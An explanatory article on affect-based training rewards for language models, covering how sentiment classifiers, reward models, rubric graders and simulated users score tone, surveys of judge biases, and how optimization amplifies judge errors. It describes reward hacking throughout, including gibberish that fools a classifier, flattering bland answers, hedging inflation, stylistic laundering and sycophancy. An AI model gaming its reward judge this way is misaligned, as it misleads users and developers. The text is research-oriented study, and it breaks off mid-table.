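# Using automated judges of tone as training rewards, and how such rewards fail

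## How a judgment of tone becomes a training reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a vast body of text. That alone does not teach them to answer questions properly or tactfully, so developers train them further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the score depends on how an answer sounds, or on the mood it leaves a user in, it is called an affect-based reward. Developers have used such rewards to make text more cheerful, to stop chatbots from lecturing people whose requests they refuse, and to reduce flattery.

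A second language model can judge whether a refusal is preachy, though with some errors, and no ordinary program can. This makes the model attractive as a source of training reward, but training on its judgments will also reward responses that it wrongly approves.

Tone is the emotional colour and register of an answer, as distinct from what the answer asserts. Sentiment is a narrower term for an answer's position on a scale from negative to positive. Framing is the choice of words and emphasis used to present a given set of facts. For example, a surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate.

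### The training loop

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert describes this training as largely about the style of language and preferences that are hard to quantify, so tone has always been a large part of it.

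The model being trained is called the policy, and whatever scores its answers is called the judge. In each round, the policy receives a prompt and samples one or more answers, the judge gives each answer a number, and an algorithm uses those numbers to adjust the policy's weights. Two algorithms are common. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far the policy can change in a single update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's mean more likely and the rest less likely. The score often combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals cover, and attributes the trained model's behaviour to the choice of signals and their relative weights.

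The judge's score is a proxy reward, used in place of a better measure of quality, the gold reward, which is usually impractical to compute millions of times. A considered human verdict would be the natural gold reward, but researchers often simulate it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a large reward model replaces the human judge and a smaller one is trained to reproduce its scores. Researchers can then compute both rewards throughout training.

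Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. The typical case in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) is a policy that drifts into language which the reward model rates highly and which is nonetheless poor or unnatural. The usual defence is a penalty on drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalized reward as

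$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the judge's score, $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy now gives to that answer, and $\rho(y\mid x)$ the probability that the original model gave to it. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, hence the name "KL penalty". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives essentially this objective, and for the same reason: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

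Ziegler and colleagues also give the policy that would maximize this objective exactly:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two answers were equally likely under the original model and the judge's scores for them differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$. The formula has no term for accuracy or usefulness, so if the judge measures only tone, only the original model, $\rho$, protects the content of the answers.

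### A sentiment classifier as the judge

The simplest judge of tone is a classifier, a small model that estimates whether a text is positive or negative. Ziegler and colleagues used one in a controlled test of their method. Their policy was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a collection of books and wrote the next 24. The classifier, trained on Amazon product reviews, read the passage and continuation together and returned the log odds that the combined text was a positive review. A score of 0 meant an even chance, and higher scores meant more confidence that the text was positive.

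The further the policy moved from the original model, the higher its score rose and the less natural its text became. Without any KL penalty, the model gave the same continuation to each of three unrelated passages printed in the paper: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's mean score for such output was about +8.0, or 99.97 percent positive. Adding a bonus for variety made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish.

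This is the most blatant form of reward hacking, but it is less worrying than some of what follows because anyone who reads a single output will notice it. To prevent it in their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues explicitly relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, while the reward covered style.

Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, rebuilt the arrangement on a scale that a student project can afford. The policy was again GPT-2, this time adapted to film reviews, and the judge was DistilBERT, a compact language model that they used as a sentiment classifier. After PPO training, mean sentiment on prompts held back from training rose from 0.27 to 0.80. (That is a classifier's score, and Anand and Getzen report no human ratings beside it.)

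The researchers looked for the source of the cheerfulness in the network. Almost every trained weight was nearly unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to its old value, and the components that promote words such as "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless" remained. When the researchers multiplied the activations of the most negative components by ten, mean sentiment fell back to 0.43. So the reward had taught the model to avoid negative language that it could still produce. This shows that a policy can satisfy a judge of sentiment with very little change to its weights. The finding may not carry over to larger models, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and PPO is designed to make small changes.

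### A reward model trained on human preferences

A classifier trained on shopping reviews has an odd idea of what makes a scene in a novel happy. The second construction replaces it with a reward model, a judge that learns from people's choices. Ziegler and colleagues showed hired labellers a passage with four possible continuations and asked for the most "positive and happy" one, taking into account the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. The reward model $r$ then learned to give the chosen continuation $y_b$ a high value of

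$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

which is the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's choice. A passage and a continuation go in, and one number comes out. Most RLHF follows the same pattern, usually with pairs of answers in place of fours and with general quality in place of happiness.

About 5,000 such choices were enough. Labellers preferred the resulting policy to the untrained model in 88 percent of cases, and to the policy trained on the review classifier in 77 percent. Each policy had learned to write text that its own judge rated positive, so the gap between them reflects how far the classifier was from what readers meant by "positive". The printed samples suggest that the classifier-trained policy had learned to write like a customer review. In the middle of a tense fantasy scene, a character announces, "I love this. I love this whole room." Another continuation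 breaks off to recommend the story to the reader.

The human judgments were themselves inconsistent. When two of the researchers independently picked the happiest of four continuations, they agreed about 60 percent of the time. Two hired labellers agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Some of the apparent error in a judge of tone is therefore disagreement among the people whose taste it is supposed to copy.

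In the same project, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labellers liked least. Ordinarily this would have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. Nothing in the training loop checked the sign of the reward, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only when the run had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can.

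### A prompted judge with a rubric

Developers no longer have to train a judge. They can write an instruction to a general-purpose language model and use its reply. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) contains a typical instruction, headed "Response Tone", which tells the model to rate the formality of a text from 0 (extremely casual) to 10 (extremely formal) and return only the number. Formality is only one aspect of tone, and a 7 passed to the training algorithm doesn't indicate which aspect was rated. Numerical ratings can also drift. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked human labellers for scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as the labellers got used to the policy's changing output.

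A rubric makes the instruction more specific by listing criteria, each with a weight. In the version *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and replies True or False. The reward is the criterion's weight if True and zero otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that each criterion make sense on its own, and that factual correctness outweigh style.

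OpenAI applied the idea to the manner of refusals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no propositions, for instance that a response contains a short apology, or that it contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request or values. A grader model reads the conversation and answers each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$, and the total reward for prompt $p$ and completion $c$ is

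$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. To set the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues generated sets of completions whose correct order they knew in advance (a good refusal, some preachy or illogical ones, one that complied with the harmful request) and penalized any weighting under which a better completion failed to beat a worse one by at least a full point.

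The grader's size strongly affected both its accuracy and the policy's behavior. On 518 completions that researchers had labelled by hand, average accuracy across the propositions ranged from 44 percent for the smallest grader to 94 percent for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. With small graders, the policy learned mostly to refuse, but its refusals were in good style. With mid-sized graders, it refused less often, but the style of its refusals got worse. Only the largest grader produced good results on both refusal rate and style.

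In human evaluations, the model trained with this method combined safety and willingness to help better than a model trained on human safety data, with a combined score of 97.1 against 91.7. But the evaluators judged whether the model refused or complied, not how it spoke. The evidence on refusal style comes from applying the grader's own propositions to new prompts, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in training and evaluation may therefore be correlated. This problem is common with rewards for tone, because the only cheap way to check them is with a judge very similar to the one used in training.

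*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, gives a rubric for everyday conversation. The model acts as its own judge, comparing its answers in pairs against a set of rubrics to produce a ranking rather than a score. One of the core rubrics asks for an "objective and grounded" tone without unwarranted flattery. Two further rules, which Moonshot added to prevent reward hacking, forbid opening with a compliment and explaining why the response is good. The report acknowledges that because the rules also penalise disclaimers and hedging, they may favour answers that sound confident where the matter is uncertain.

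According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling users what they want to hear. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the most recent version of the older GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

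These are large improvements in a widely used product, and the best public evidence that a reward of this kind can work. The card does not specify what produced the training score (a prompted judge is the obvious guess) or whether the same instrument produced the test results. If it did, the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 shows that the policy learned to score better with the judge, but not necessarily that it stopped flattering people. Rewards for personality can go wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a "Nerdy" persona and a reward signal that favoured talk of goblins.

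### A simulated user who reports a mood

The fourth way to construct the reward is to score the listener's reaction instead of the answer. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a user with a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. The simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation. Real users' reactions can also supply a reward, though less directly. In 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT as a reward signal, and concluded that such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

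### Three answers about a business plan

An invented case shows how a judge of tone and a careful reader can part company. Suppose a user plans to sell meal boxes by subscription and asks for criticism of the plan. Each box brings in $4 after costs. The average customer buys ten boxes. Advertising costs $60 for every new customer. The plan therefore loses $20 on each customer it wins, and the policy samples three answers:

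- Harsh: "You pay $60 for customers who are worth $40. Did you even do the arithmetic? Nobody sane would lend you money for this."
- Clear and civil: "As it stands, the plan loses $20 per customer: $60 to win one, $40 back over ten boxes. Customers need to stay for more than fifteen boxes, or growth will only add to the losses."
- Bland: "Thank you for sharing such a thoughtful plan. There are real strengths here, and as with any new venture, some of the cost assumptions may be worth revisiting over time."

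Under its rubric, the judge scores whether the answer is respectful and supportive, while the careful reader scores whether it gives the user the criticism they wanted, in a form they can use. The scores below, out of 10, are made up but plausible. Each is listed with the answer's distance from the group's mean. GRPO trains on this distance, shown here before any rescaling.

| Answer | Tone judge | Distance from mean | Careful reader | Distance from mean |
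|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 2 | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| Clear and civil | 7 | +1 | 9 | +4 |
| Bland | 9 | +3 | 1 | −4 |

The tone judge and the careful reader would both reinforce the clear answer, and both would discourage rudeness, or at least not encourage it. But the tone judge reinforces the bland answer three times as strongly as the clear one, while the careful reader would have suppressed it. The judge applied its rubric correctly, because the bland answer is the most supportive of the three.

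Mixing in other rewards helps, up to a point. If the tone judge's score has weight $\alpha$ and the careful reader's score has the remaining weight, the bland answer beats the clear one only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.8, which no sensible developer would choose. But the bland answer beats the harsh one, which at least tells the user about the $20 loss, once $\alpha$ exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. In practice, developers have no careful reader, so they mix in another proxy, which quite possibly favors pleasant prose too.

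The KL penalty will not do much here either. It worked against the gibberish of 2019 because no ordinary language model writes like that, but an ordinary model does write bland answers like this one. If training makes the bland answer four times as likely as before, the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.14 points, while the tone judge scores that answer 2 points higher than the clear one.

The scores in this table could lead to several exploits. If the thank-you and the mild encouragement score well on business plans, they will probably score well on medical questions and bereavements too, and the policy may settle into the same flat tone whatever the question. This exploit is known as uniform neutrality. If the judge scores "may be worth revisiting" highly because it sounds gentle, caveats and vague wording can multiply until no answer commits to anything, which is called hedging inflation.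 The harsh answer could also return in politer words. "With the greatest respect, arithmetic may not be where your talents lie" is still an insult, but a judge that attends to wording may well give it a 7. This is stylistic laundering, in which the policy changes the wording to raise the score but keeps the objectionable content.

Replacing the rubric with a simulated user would add another way to reward flattery. Someone who has spent months on a plan feels better when told it is brilliant, and a reward computed from that feeling at the end of the conversation is fixed before the first $60 customer cancels.

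## How language-model judges react to tone

In the business-plan example, the tone judge preferred the gentlest answer because its rubric called for support. Most judges have instructions that cover helpfulness, accuracy or depth but not tone, yet an answer's tone still changes their verdicts. To measure the effect, researchers have a language model rewrite an answer in another tone, then have the judge evaluate the new version. In the most thorough tests of this kind, judges usually rated the emotional version lower, even when the emotion was cheerfulness.

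### Four moods and a maths problem

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that later work has reused. Its benchmark, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), covers twelve biases, from favouring whichever answer comes first to trusting invented citations. For the sentiment test, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each maths or science question. Both reached the right result, but one was clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and was told to keep the content, length and conclusion the same. The angry version of a sum about the price of two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

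A judge unaffected by tone should give the same verdict on an answer before and after its tone is rewritten. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Ye and colleagues tested six judges and found rates from 0.65 for Qwen2 to 0.80 for ChatGPT, although all six repeated at least 97 percent of their verdicts when given the same pair of answers twice. Padding an answer with redundant phrases changed far fewer verdicts than rewriting its tone did.

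Emotional language consistently counted against the answer that contained it. It lowered a judge's accuracy when it was in the better answer and tended to raise accuracy when it was in the worse one. Cheerfulness did the least damage and fear the most. Ye and colleagues suggest that the models may have inherited the human habit of letting feelings steer judgment, but that habit should sometimes work in an emotional answer's favour. The results look more like a bias against emotional language in maths answers.

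### The judges of 2026

After two years, the judges in that study are obsolete. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated nine of the twelve tests in October 2026 with seven language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. At the median, a 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much per verdict as a decision model, so decision models are a tempting source of reward for training runs that need a score for every sampled answer.

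A raw count of changed verdicts mixes bias with inconsistency, because some judges change their minds when they simply see the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that come from repetition. With RR for the robustness rate and CR for the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition, the excess is

$$E = (1-\mathrm{RR}) - (1-\mathrm{CR}) = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR}$$

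Suppose that repetition alone changes 10 of a judge's 100 verdicts, so CR is 0.90, and that an angry tone by itself would change 20. Chance also reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so the experimenter counts 26 changed verdicts. The robustness rate (RR) is then 0.74, and the excess, CR minus RR, is 0.16, a little below the true figure of 0.20. As long as chance acts equally often on both sendings, the excess can understate a bias but never overstate it. The typical decision model would look steadier than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate alone, but in only three by the excess.

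The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for two of the tests, followed by the judges' accuracy in the sentiment test. For the groups, the first two columns show the range and the last three show the median.

| Judges | Excess, order of answers | Excess, sentiment | Accuracy on original pairs | Emotion on better answer | Emotion on worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 37 | 17 | 87% | 71% | 82% |
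| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 30 | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| Five language models of 2026 | 1 to 6 | 29 to 38 | 97% | 30% | 99% |
| Eight decision models | 8 to 24 | 24 to 39 | 99% | 42% | 100% |

Position bias, the best-known fault of language-model judges, has almost disappeared from the 2026 models. Their reaction to sentiment has not weakened, and the oldest judge in the table reacts least. Developers can evidently train away at least position bias, but general progress has not removed the reaction to tone.

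Accuracies of 42 and 30 percent are below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so emotion on the better answer makes most of these judges prefer the worse one. The excess looks milder than the fall in accuracy only because it averages over both placements, and emotion on the worse answer changes almost nothing. A test that puts the emotional tone only on the worse answer will therefore make a judge that penalizes emotion look robust.

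All four moods had the same kind of effect, but to different degrees. When the better answer had a cheerful tone, the median 2026 language-model judge kept 56 percent of its verdicts, compared with 25 percent for a sad tone, 24 percent for a fearful one and 20 percent for an angry one. The decision models kept somewhat more of their verdicts, especially when the tone was angry.

Most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, mainly changed close verdicts, so a decision model's own probability gave some warning of which verdicts might flip. An emotional tone on the better answer also overturned confident verdicts. Averaged over both placements, an emotional tone lowered the probability that the median decision model gave to the answer carrying it by 0.27. If a training algorithm uses this probability as its reward, such a shift changes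 the reward even when the verdict stays the same.

When an emotional rewrite flipped the verdict of one 2026 language-model judge, it also flipped another's in 81 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent when the first judge's verdict did not change. Decision models and language models flipped on the same rewrites almost as often. Adding a second judge is therefore unlikely to help much in catching the mistakes that emotional wording causes in the first.

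Lukassen and colleagues warn that an angry or fearful rewrite may also make an answer less clear, and clarity is most of what separated the two original answers. Only rewrites that keep clarity the same could show how much of the effect is a reaction to tone. The test items make the problem worse. In one, the "worse" answer to a sum about the price of a pen ends "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". In another, a longer walk at the zoo becomes an "elongated duration of ambulation". After the rewrite, the judge may therefore have to choose between a correct sum explained angrily and one explained in slang. It is far from obvious which a reader should prefer, yet accuracy is measured as agreement with a label assigned before the rewrite.

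The fall from 99 to 42 percent shows that when two answers are both correct, tone can outweigh a modest difference in clarity. It doesn't show that judges choose calm wrong answers over emotional right ones. This is still a problem for a training reward, because a capable policy will often produce several correct answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm will reinforce whichever the judge rates highest. The items also come entirely from maths and science exercises, where emotion is out of place, so they don't show how the same judges would treat warmth in an answer to someone whose father has just died.

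### A study that found almost no effect

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that at first seem to contradict all this. The judge in its detailed breakdown was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. A negative tone lowered the judge's scores by an average of 0.07 points, the smallest effect of the seven negative cues. A note claiming that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered them by 1.56, an attribution to a disreputable author by 0.94, and complaints about missing citations by 0.79.

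These figures are changes in the mean score of a single answer on a scale from 1 to 10, whereas Lukassen and colleagues counted reversed choices between two answers. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a judge would give each of two correct answers a 7, but has a slight bias against anger. The angry answer may still get a 7 nearly every time, since the judge can only give whole numbers. If one angry answer in fourteen dropped by a point, the average loss would be about 0.07. But if the same judge has to choose the better of the two answers, the slight bias may decide the choice every time. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because emotional rewrites also reversed choices that the decision models had been confident about.

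The choice of judge probably also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model in the October 2026 comparison, reacted least to sentiment, and ChatGPT was the steadiest judge in the original CALM test. Llama-3.1-8B may be another model too weak to be affected by tone. Xu and colleagues tested six other judges but break the scores down by type of cue only for Llama-3.1-8B.

Their positive sentiment condition is misleadingly named, because it replaces plain words with scholarly ones. A man lying on moss becomes "situated" on it, and the forest becomes a "biome". Llama-3.1-8B scored these versions 0.17 points higher on average, which shows a small preference for academic wording rather than for cheerfulness. The negative condition is closer to CALM's, with "wretched, damp moss" and a "miserable" forest.

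This study has stronger evidence than the others that its rewrites preserved quality. Graduate students in computer science compared 250 of the sentiment rewrites with the originals on a scale where 3 meant equal quality, and the average for overall quality was 2.97. Nobody has established that CALM's angry answers to math problems are as good as the originals. Xu and colleagues also examined the judge's internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. For four kinds of altered answer, including those with scholarly wording, most activations lay far from those for the unaltered answers, although the scholarly wording had raised scores by only 0.17 points. A nearly unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the model did not detect the change.

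### Emotion on the worse answer

CALM mostly shows judges punishing emotion. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite fault, favoring emotion, with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. A language model took pairs of answers that people had ranked, removed emotional language from the preferred answer and added it to the rejected one. The benchmark measures the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after this change, so a high figure means that emotion made the rejected answer more attractive.

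For sentiment, the figure ranged from 3 percent for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 51 percent for Prometheus-7B, an open model trained specifically for judging. It was above 20 percent for all four specialised text-writing judges, below 10 percent for most of the larger general-purpose models, and between 5 and 15 percent for the seven reward models.

The low figures for strong judges fit the last column of the table above, where emotion on the worse answer did almost no harm. They don't show that these judges are indifferent to tone, because this design cannot detect a judge that marks answers down for emotion. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard altered pairs on which it no longer agreed with the human ranking. This removed pairs whose quality really had changed, but also pairs in which the added emotion misled Gemini. Since the same rewrites tend to mislead other judges, this filter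 can make the figures too low. The measure also makes no correction for chance, which can make them too high. Across all the biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, which looks more like instability than a steady pull towards the worse answer. The counts for Prometheus were 1,251 and 352, which do show a clear pull.

The benchmark also varies how confidently an answer speaks. Judges' treatment of vagueness and uncertainty is a large enough subject to need separate discussion.

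### Length gets mixed up with tone

Expressing warmth makes a reply longer. "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting" adds only sympathy and five words to a piece of advice, so a judge that appears to reward sympathy may simply be rewarding length.

The direction of length bias depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, roughly 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. Claude's margin is only six pairs out of fifty, which is weak evidence that it favours shorter answers, but its score is clearly different from those of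 the Llama and Gemini models. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

One version's behavior as a judge does not reliably predict how later versions in the same model family will behave. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language-model judges penalized the better answer when it was padded, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose accuracy fell from 96 to 85 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rewarded padding wherever it appeared. The tests differ in design, so the contrast between the older and newer Gemini models is only suggestive. Still, a developer could find that one judge rewards a sympathetic sentence and its successor penalizes it, for reasons unrelated to sympathy.

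### Putting a price on tone

Suppose that a developer already has a reward model and wants to know how much it pays for a positive tone. One approach is regression. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had a language model label the answers in a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic for a list of features. Some of the features were qualities that developers want to reward and others were qualities that they don't. The researchers then fitted the scores of open-source reward models to the labels. In simplified form, the equation is

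$$r(x,y) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, as before, $f_j$ records how far the answer has feature $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to explain. The coefficient $\beta_j$, which the paper calls the feature's imprint, estimates how much the score rises with that feature when the other listed features stay the same. Sentiment was among the features with the largest imprints.

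The method is inexpensive and uses answers as they occur in real data, but it controls only for the other features on its list. Answers that grant a request probably sound more positive than refusals. If the list has no good measure of whether the answer helped, the regression will attribute to cheerful tone some of the reward that was given for helping. The labels also come from a language model, so its errors in labeling sentiment will affect the coefficients.

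A counterfactual rewrite changes one property of an answer, such as its tone, and keeps everything else the same. Comparing the scores of the two versions then shows how tone affects the judge. But when a language model does the rewriting, it rarely changes only the tone. It also corrects spelling, tidies the layout and replaces odd phrases with ones it uses more often, and all of these changes may affect a reward model's score.

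Comparing an answer with a single rewrite can give the wrong sign for the effect of warmth, because the rewrite may change other things too. In an invented example, a reward model gives 5.0 to a warm answer with two spelling mistakes. A language model removes the warmth and also corrects the spelling without being asked, and the score rises to 5.2, as if warmth lowered the score. When the same language model puts the warmth back into the corrected version, the score rises to 5.9. The two rewritten versions both have correct spelling and differ mainly in warmth, so comparing them gives warmth a value of +0.7. In the first rewrite, correcting the spelling added 0.9 points, which hid the loss from removing the warmth.

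Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) made this double rewriting into an estimator in *RATE*. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ without the property and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite with it. For answers that have the property to begin with, the estimated effect is the average of

$$r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

When an answer lacks the property, the steps are reversed. The rewriter adds the property and then removes it, and the estimate is the first rewrite's score minus the second's. In both cases the comparison is between two rewrites and doesn't use the original answer's score, so the rewriter's general habits affect both scores and cancel out.

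The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. If it lengthens an answer whenever it adds warmth and shortens it whenever it removes warmth, the estimate still includes the effect of length. If anger always makes an explanation harder to follow, more rewrites by the same model won't separate the effect of anger from the effect of lost clarity, and someone has to check the texts or ask readers.

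The CALM test could include another easy step, in which GPT-4-Turbo turns each angry answer back into a neutral one before the judge compares it with its rival. If the judges then returned to their original verdicts, the change in verdicts would not be due to rewriting itself, but to either the anger or the loss of clarity that comes with it.

### Dialect and the names of groups

Older classifiers, which are still the cheapest judges of tone to run, make another kind of mistake. They can label text hostile or gloomy because of the way some groups of people speak, or merely because it mentions those groups. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive when it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the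 human labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the same mistake, however well it fits them.

The names of groups cause similar errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) traced one case to the training data, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors. The word "gay" appeared in about 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. A classifier trained on these comments treated the word as a sign of toxicity and gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements in which people described themselves. Sentiment classifiers have a milder version of the problem. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems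 on sentences that differed only in a name or a pronoun. Many systems consistently gave slightly higher emotional intensity scores to sentences associated with one race or one gender.

Whether a policy inherits a judge's bias against a word depends on whether the word appears in the prompt or in the sampled answers. Suppose a judge reads the whole conversation and deducts 0.3 points for the word "gay". If the word is in the user's question, every sampled answer loses 0.3. Under GRPO, the group's mean also falls by 0.3, so each answer's distance from the mean stays the same and the error does no harm. If only one sampled answer uses the word, only that answer loses points, and training makes it less likely. Over many such prompts, the policy would learn to answer a gay user's question about family law in general terms, without naming the user's situation. It would also learn to avoid dialect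 that the judge penalizes, even when a user wants a story written in it.

Modern reward models may have related faults, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues put a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better of two answers. This caused the seven reward models to reverse 15 to 35 percent of their correct verdicts in the gender test and 18 to 55 percent in the race test. The researchers interpret this as discrimination, but it might also be a reasonable response to a chatbot that opens its answer with an irrelevant and false claim about itself. The benchmark includes no harmless statement for comparison.

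Lukassen and colleagues did include a neutral identity as a control. They added a note after the two answers giving one of the assistants an identity, and found that "female" or "refugee" changed no more verdicts than "software engineer". But their judges were language models and decision models, and the note was outside the answer, so the result doesn't show that reward models are free of this bias. Repeating the JudgeBiasBench test with "I am a software engineer" in front of the better answer would show how much of the penalty is due to race and gender.

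## Why training magnifies a judge's errors

When a judge only grades finished answers, its mistakes do harm in proportion to how often they occur. They do more harm when the judge's score is used as a training reward, because the policy learns to write more of whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. Past some point the judge's score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Several experiments have measured this for reward models of general quality, but there is much less evidence for judges of tone.

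### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

As the first section showed, the best possible policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty, written $\beta$ there, and a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

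where $\rho$ is again the original model's probability and $r$ the judge's score. That this policy is the best one follows from an identity that holds for any policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

Training maximizes the left side. The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ does better than every other policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as an "exponential tilting" of this kind and shows that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

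The three answers about the meal-box business illustrate this. The example is constructed, and its scores, which run from 0 to 1, differ a little from the earlier ones. The harsh answer has a true quality of 0.5 and a tone score of 0.2, the clear and civil answer has 0.9 and 0.7, and the bland answer has 0.2 and 1.0. Before training, the policy gives the bland answer one time in twenty. The table shows the best policy for each penalty.

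| Penalty $\lambda$ | Harsh | Clear and civil | Bland | Mean tone score | Mean quality | KL divergence |
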